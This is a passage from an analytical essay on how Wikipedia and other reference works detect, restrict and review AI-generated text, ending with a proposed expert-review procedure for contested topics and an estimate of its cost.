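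Under the rule, editors also should not punish anyone for writing style alone, since some people write like LLMs. Alex Lum, a longtime administrator, told Information Age that volunteers often point to em dashes as a sign of AI, although Wikipedia's own style calls for them. A line left over from a chatbot's reply, such as "I can rewrite this if you like", is much better evidence.

### Finding AI text

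WikiProject AI Cleanup, a group of volunteers who find and remove bad AI text, estimated that AI had generated about 20% of new articles and drafts in late 2025 and 15% to 16% in early 2026. The March rule came too late to explain much of the fall. The November guideline and the faster deletions may have discouraged people from submitting AI text. But the estimate would also fall if people got better at disguising AI text, or if newer models wrote in ways volunteers didn't recognize.

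Wiki Education, a nonprofit that runs Wikipedia assignments for university students, checks their work with a commercial AI detector called Pangram. The share of work it flagged peaked in spring 2025 and fell to just above 10% after staff began training and warning students, according to Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026). The organization says it has no good way to measure how much AI text Pangram misses.

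Detectors also flag human writing as AI-generated. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, a 2024 study, set two detectors to flag 1% of articles from before GPT-3.5, which were presumably all human work. The detectors then flagged just over 5% of new English articles, or about 500 in every 10,000. With a 1% error rate, up to 100 of those 500 flags, or one in five, would be mistakes.

Pangram seems to do better. In Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026), the organization's technology chief, Sage Ross, said that it ran years of old student work through Pangram, which flagged nothing from before ChatGPT's launch. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reports that Pangram flagged 178 of 3,078 new articles, and that about half of the staff spent a month reviewing them. More than two-thirds of the 178 contained plausible sentences that cited a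 real, relevant source that did not contain the information. Because staff reviewed only flagged articles, nobody knows how often the students' own writing has the same problem.

On Wikipedia, even a very high AI-detector score does not justify immediate deletion, as 林 (2026) explains in *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源*. An administrator needs clearer evidence, such as leftover chatbot replies or references that don't exist, and one bad reference isn't enough. Since September 24, 2026, Wikipedia's visual editor has warned people who paste text that carries hidden information from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot or DeepSeek. They can keep the text but have to give a reason. Anyone who retypes the text would presumably not see the warning.

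Once Wikipedia editors have established that a user has a history of adding AI text, *Presumptive removal of AI-generated content* allows them to undo that user's edits without reviewing each one. This saves a great deal of time, but it would also remove any accurate paragraph the user had added on a minority theory.

Most of this work concerns sources. In one case 林 describes, an AI-written passage about the beetle *Estola albosignata* cited real but irrelevant German and French publications, and the French one was about a different organism. Volunteers can catch this by opening the references, but that check doesn't reveal a one-sided choice of accurate sources.

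### Bans and limits elsewhere

German Wikipedia banned LLM-written articles in February 2026, with almost two-thirds of voters in favor. According to heise online, editors there can still use AI for translation, research and finding errors. The vote was much narrower than English Wikipedia's, which suggests that German editors disagreed more about a ban, though doubters there may just have been more likely to vote.

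Ukrainian Wikipedia adopted a similar guideline in May. The Ukrainian site InternetUA reported that editors may use an LLM to proofread their own text, translate between languages they know, or look for reliable sources. Whoever adds the text is responsible for it.

The preprint site arXiv restricts submissions without trying to establish who wrote them. Since late 2025, its computer science section has accepted review articles only after a journal or conference has peer-reviewed them. LLMs had made these articles easy to produce, and encyclopedias rely on them heavily because they summarize a field. In October 2026, arXiv also limited each submitter to two papers a month, calling this a stopgap. Submissions still rose that month, from 40,363 to 42,152, according to Times Higher Education. A per-person cap does little if many more people submit, and it restricts careful authors as much as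 careless ones.

### The case against bans

A ban can keep useful articles out of an encyclopedia. In October 2002, a program called Rambot used census data to add 33,832 short articles about places in the United States, increasing Wikipedia's size by 40%, as Rickard recounts in *An Intelligent Wikipedia*. Rambot was not an LLM, but the March rule would exclude gene articles like WikiCrow's, which reviewers found better supported than Wikipedia's.

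The restriction on LLM use may also exclude people who lack confidence in their English. A commenter on Wikimedia Phabricator, where Wikipedia's developers discuss software, wrote that such people account for a fair amount of LLM use on English Wikipedia. The translation exception covers only articles that already exist in another language's Wikipedia, so a Brazilian geneticist who knows a dispute thoroughly could have an LLM fix the grammar of an English draft, but couldn't write the draft in Portuguese and have an LLM translate it.

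Volunteers are also slow, and an LLM could in principle revise every relevant article on the day a major study appeared. But Grokipedia stopped updating for about five months, which weakens this argument. According to InternetUA, Jimmy Wales has suggested using AI agents to alert editors to niche news they would otherwise miss. This would provide some of the speed without letting the agents edit. Kitson (2026) reports in *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says* that Wales considers invented output less common than it was but still "very, very bad".

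The most common objection is that editors can't enforce the rule, because people can disguise AI text and easily stretch the exceptions. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding Hallucinations to Wikipedia Articles* described a translation project whose contractors pasted articles into chatbots, although they had instructions to check the result.

AI text can also enter a reference work through the sources it cites. The marketing firm Graphite estimated that about half of new web articles have been mainly AI-generated since early 2025, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026). French Wikipedia cited 2,187 of the roughly 20,000 largely AI-generated sites that the news outlet Next had identified, according to LaLIST's *Sites d'infos générés par IA* (2026).

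Enforcement can hurt innocent people too. In *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, an editor with 16 years' experience described being falsely accused of adding AI text to an article, and a "bruising" attempt to have the accusation corrected. This is only the editor's account, but with thousands of articles to check, there will be other mistakes.

The ban is still useful despite these objections. It can reduce AI writing even if many editors break it, and it lets volunteers reject a long, plausible draft without first disproving every sentence. It restricts only the writing, so editors can still use AI to find sources and spot vandalism. The objections seem strongest for articles about towns and genes, where a reader can check nearly every statement separately. They are weaker for scientific disputes, where an article can mislead by leaving things out.

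### Older safeguards for a machine author

If an encyclopedia does let an LLM write, it needs some equivalent of what signed authors, referees and public histories once provided.

First, someone must be accountable for the text. An LLM can't lose its reputation, so a named person would have to read the article, state which parts they checked, and reply to critics. Wiki Education has tried something similar. Its staff remove flagged text from live articles and ask the student to confirm each claim by quoting the source passage. A student who can do so may restore the text, whether a person or an LLM wrote it. The method seems practical, since 87% of surveyed faculty who had received alerts called them useful, but it checks only whether claims are supported, not whether the article is balanced. Signing an article without checking it could do harm, because Sun and colleagues found that people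 trusted health answers more when the answers were labeled as written by a human.

The system could save a list of positions and their holders before drafting, then compare the finished article against it to catch any dissent that was left out. The best evidence for this comes from Zyskind's test, in which a fixed template made answers far more likely to say plainly that a question was open. But its questions were about whether research existed, not about which specialists disagreed.

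A revision history would need to include the text, the model version, the instructions and the documents the model had read. Otherwise a critic could see that a sentence changed but not why. The history also has to survive rewrites, which Grokipedia's log of suggestions did not. Nobody seems to have tested whether readers or critics catch more errors when they have these records.

Dates are the easiest safeguard to add. An article should give both the date when a person last checked the evidence and the date when the text last changed, because a model can rephrase a paragraph every night without reviewing any new evidence.

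### Models as reviewers

Outside review is expensive, so developers will be tempted to give it to another model. Models can help with narrow questions, such as whether a source supports a claim. SIDE, a system from 2023, learned from the references in Wikipedia's best articles to flag citations that probably didn't support the text and to suggest better ones. University of Edinburgh's *Wikipedia at 24* describes this research favorably, but when testers compared SIDE's references with the existing ones, they were twice as likely to prefer neither as to prefer SIDE's. According to 林, Lebleu says that a volunteer's newer AI source checker still makes mistakes too. Such tools seem better at finding citations that a person should check than at repairing them.

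Judging balance is harder, because a reviewing model may have learned the same slant as the writer. One remedy is for several companies' models to draft the article separately, and to compare which positions each draft includes. If three models each leave out a minority position 30% of the time and their omissions are independent, all three will miss it in 2.7% of cases. If their omissions instead have the correlation of 0.39 that Kohli measured between models' errors, all three will miss it in around 12% of cases (using a beta-binomial model, a standard way to represent correlated yes-or-no outcomes). Three drafts would still be much safer than one, though Kohli's correlation comes from a different task.

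The person comparing the drafts should keep any position that appears in at least one of them until a specialist rules it out. Taking the majority version would discard the less common positions that the extra drafts are meant to find, as the test on Colombian law showed.

Attribution makes a draft easier to check because reviewers can send a sentence to the research group it names. They can't do this with a sentence like "Some astronomers doubt the measurements." Telling a model to name its sources may not be enough, since Liu and colleagues found that detailed instructions like this hardly changed the reports. It would be safer for the software to reject any sentence that makes a contested claim without naming who holds it and citing a source.

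Supporters of each position could then review the text. In the closest large test, reported in *Science* in 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind had an LLM write joint statements for small groups of people in the United Kingdom who disagreed about public policy. The LLM then revised the statements in response to the participants' criticisms. Participants preferred the LLM's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the revised versions took account of the minority's criticisms. This is encouraging evidence that people who disagree can improve a machine's text. However, the statements were meant to express common ground, and an encyclopedia also has to describe the remaining disagreements.

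### The Hubble tension, step by step

No encyclopedia is known to follow the whole procedure below. The comments from reviewers are invented, but the scientific positions are real.

1. **Classify the question.** Two cosmologists with no stake in the dispute agree that the expansion of the universe is settled, so the article needs no defender of a static universe. They class the size and cause of the gap as an expert dispute.
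2. **List the positions and who holds them.** Adam Riess's team argues that its measurements are sound and the gap is real. Wendy Freedman's group, which obtained a value of about 70 in 2025, argues that the data don't yet require new physics. Vivian Poulin and colleagues have proposed early dark energy as the cause.
3. **Collect each side's best source.** The holders choose it themselves, so the choice doesn't depend on search rankings. The neutral cosmologists add independent evidence, such as the measurement by Birrer and colleagues from delayed quasar light.
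4. **Draft.** The LLM writes from these sources only and attaches each contested statement to its holder.
5. **Have each side check its own account.** The draft might state that "Freedman's group believes the supernova data are wrong." The group could reply that it makes a narrower claim, and supply better wording. It has no say over how the article describes its rivals or how much space they get.
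6. **State the confidence.** Using the climate panel's terms, the article could rate the evidence for a gap as robust, with medium agreement, and the evidence for any particular cause as limited, with low agreement.
7. **Date the entry.** For example: "Specialists checked the evidence through December 5, 2026."
8. **Set a trigger for revision.** One could be an independent measurement with an uncertainty below 1 kilometer per second per megaparsec, about half that of Birrer and colleagues. A result near 67 or 73 would then be about six standard deviations from the other value. Another could be a new poll of physicists, and without either, the entry would come up for review after two years.

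The finished passage on the cause might read: "Cosmologists disagree about what causes the gap. Freedman's group argues that current data do not require new physics. Riess's team considers its measurements sound. Poulin and colleagues propose an extra ingredient in the early universe. In two recent polls, no explanation had majority support."

The first step matters most because it determines who gets to take part. For vaccines and autism, the neutral specialists should find no rival scientific position, so nobody would be invited to write one. If the rules admitted any position backed by a government agency, the CDC's page would qualify, and the remaining steps would produce false balance, however careful the review. Choosing specialists from only one school would cause the opposite error of excluding a legitimate rival position. The editors should therefore publish the classification and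 their reasons so that outsiders can challenge them.

The fifth step could also stall if one side refused to approve anything. The editors could limit the delay by setting a deadline, after which they would publish the article with the objection printed beside it.

### The cost of 1,000 articles

The hours below are rough assumptions, not measurements. They are for disputes with three positions, where one supporter of each position agrees to help and the LLM does all the drafting and formatting.

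| Task | Who does it | Expert hours per article |
|---|---|---|
| Classify the question and list positions | Two neutral specialists, 1 hour each | 2 |
| Check the sources | One of the two | 3 |
| Check each side's account | Three supporters, 2 hours each | 6 |
| Settle objections and state the confidence | The other neutral specialist | 3 |
| Total | Five people | 14 |

A thousand articles would take 14,000 hours, or almost nine years of work for one person at 1,600 hours a year. If half the articles needed a five-hour revision each year, upkeep would add 2,500 hours. The total depends most on the supporters' time. If each supporter needed eight hours instead of two, the first round would take 32,000 hours.

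A university or a large AI company could afford either figure. Finding reviewers would be harder, since the project would have to fill 5,000 places, and Citizendium struggled to get experts to approve even 160 articles. Supporters of a theory may be more motivated than Citizendium's reviewers were, because the article will describe their own work. But if a theory has only a dozen supporters, they can't review every article that mentions it.

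The checks also cover only the text the experts read. Since models often change a sentence's certainty when they rephrase it, the software would have to lock the approved wording or send every new version back to be checked. If each article were offered at three reading levels and supporters checked all three, the total for 1,000 articles would rise from 14,000 hours to 26,000.

The procedure is impractical for an encyclopedia the size of Grokipedia. If 1% of its six million articles involved an expert dispute, reviewing those 60,000 would take 840,000 hours, or 525 years of one person's work. Finding them would take another 500,000 hours if a specialist spent five minutes on each of the six million, so in practice a model would do the sorting. If it wrongly classed one dispute in ten as settled, 6,000 articles would skip the later checks, and supporters of the positions missing from those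 articles would not receive a draft to correct.
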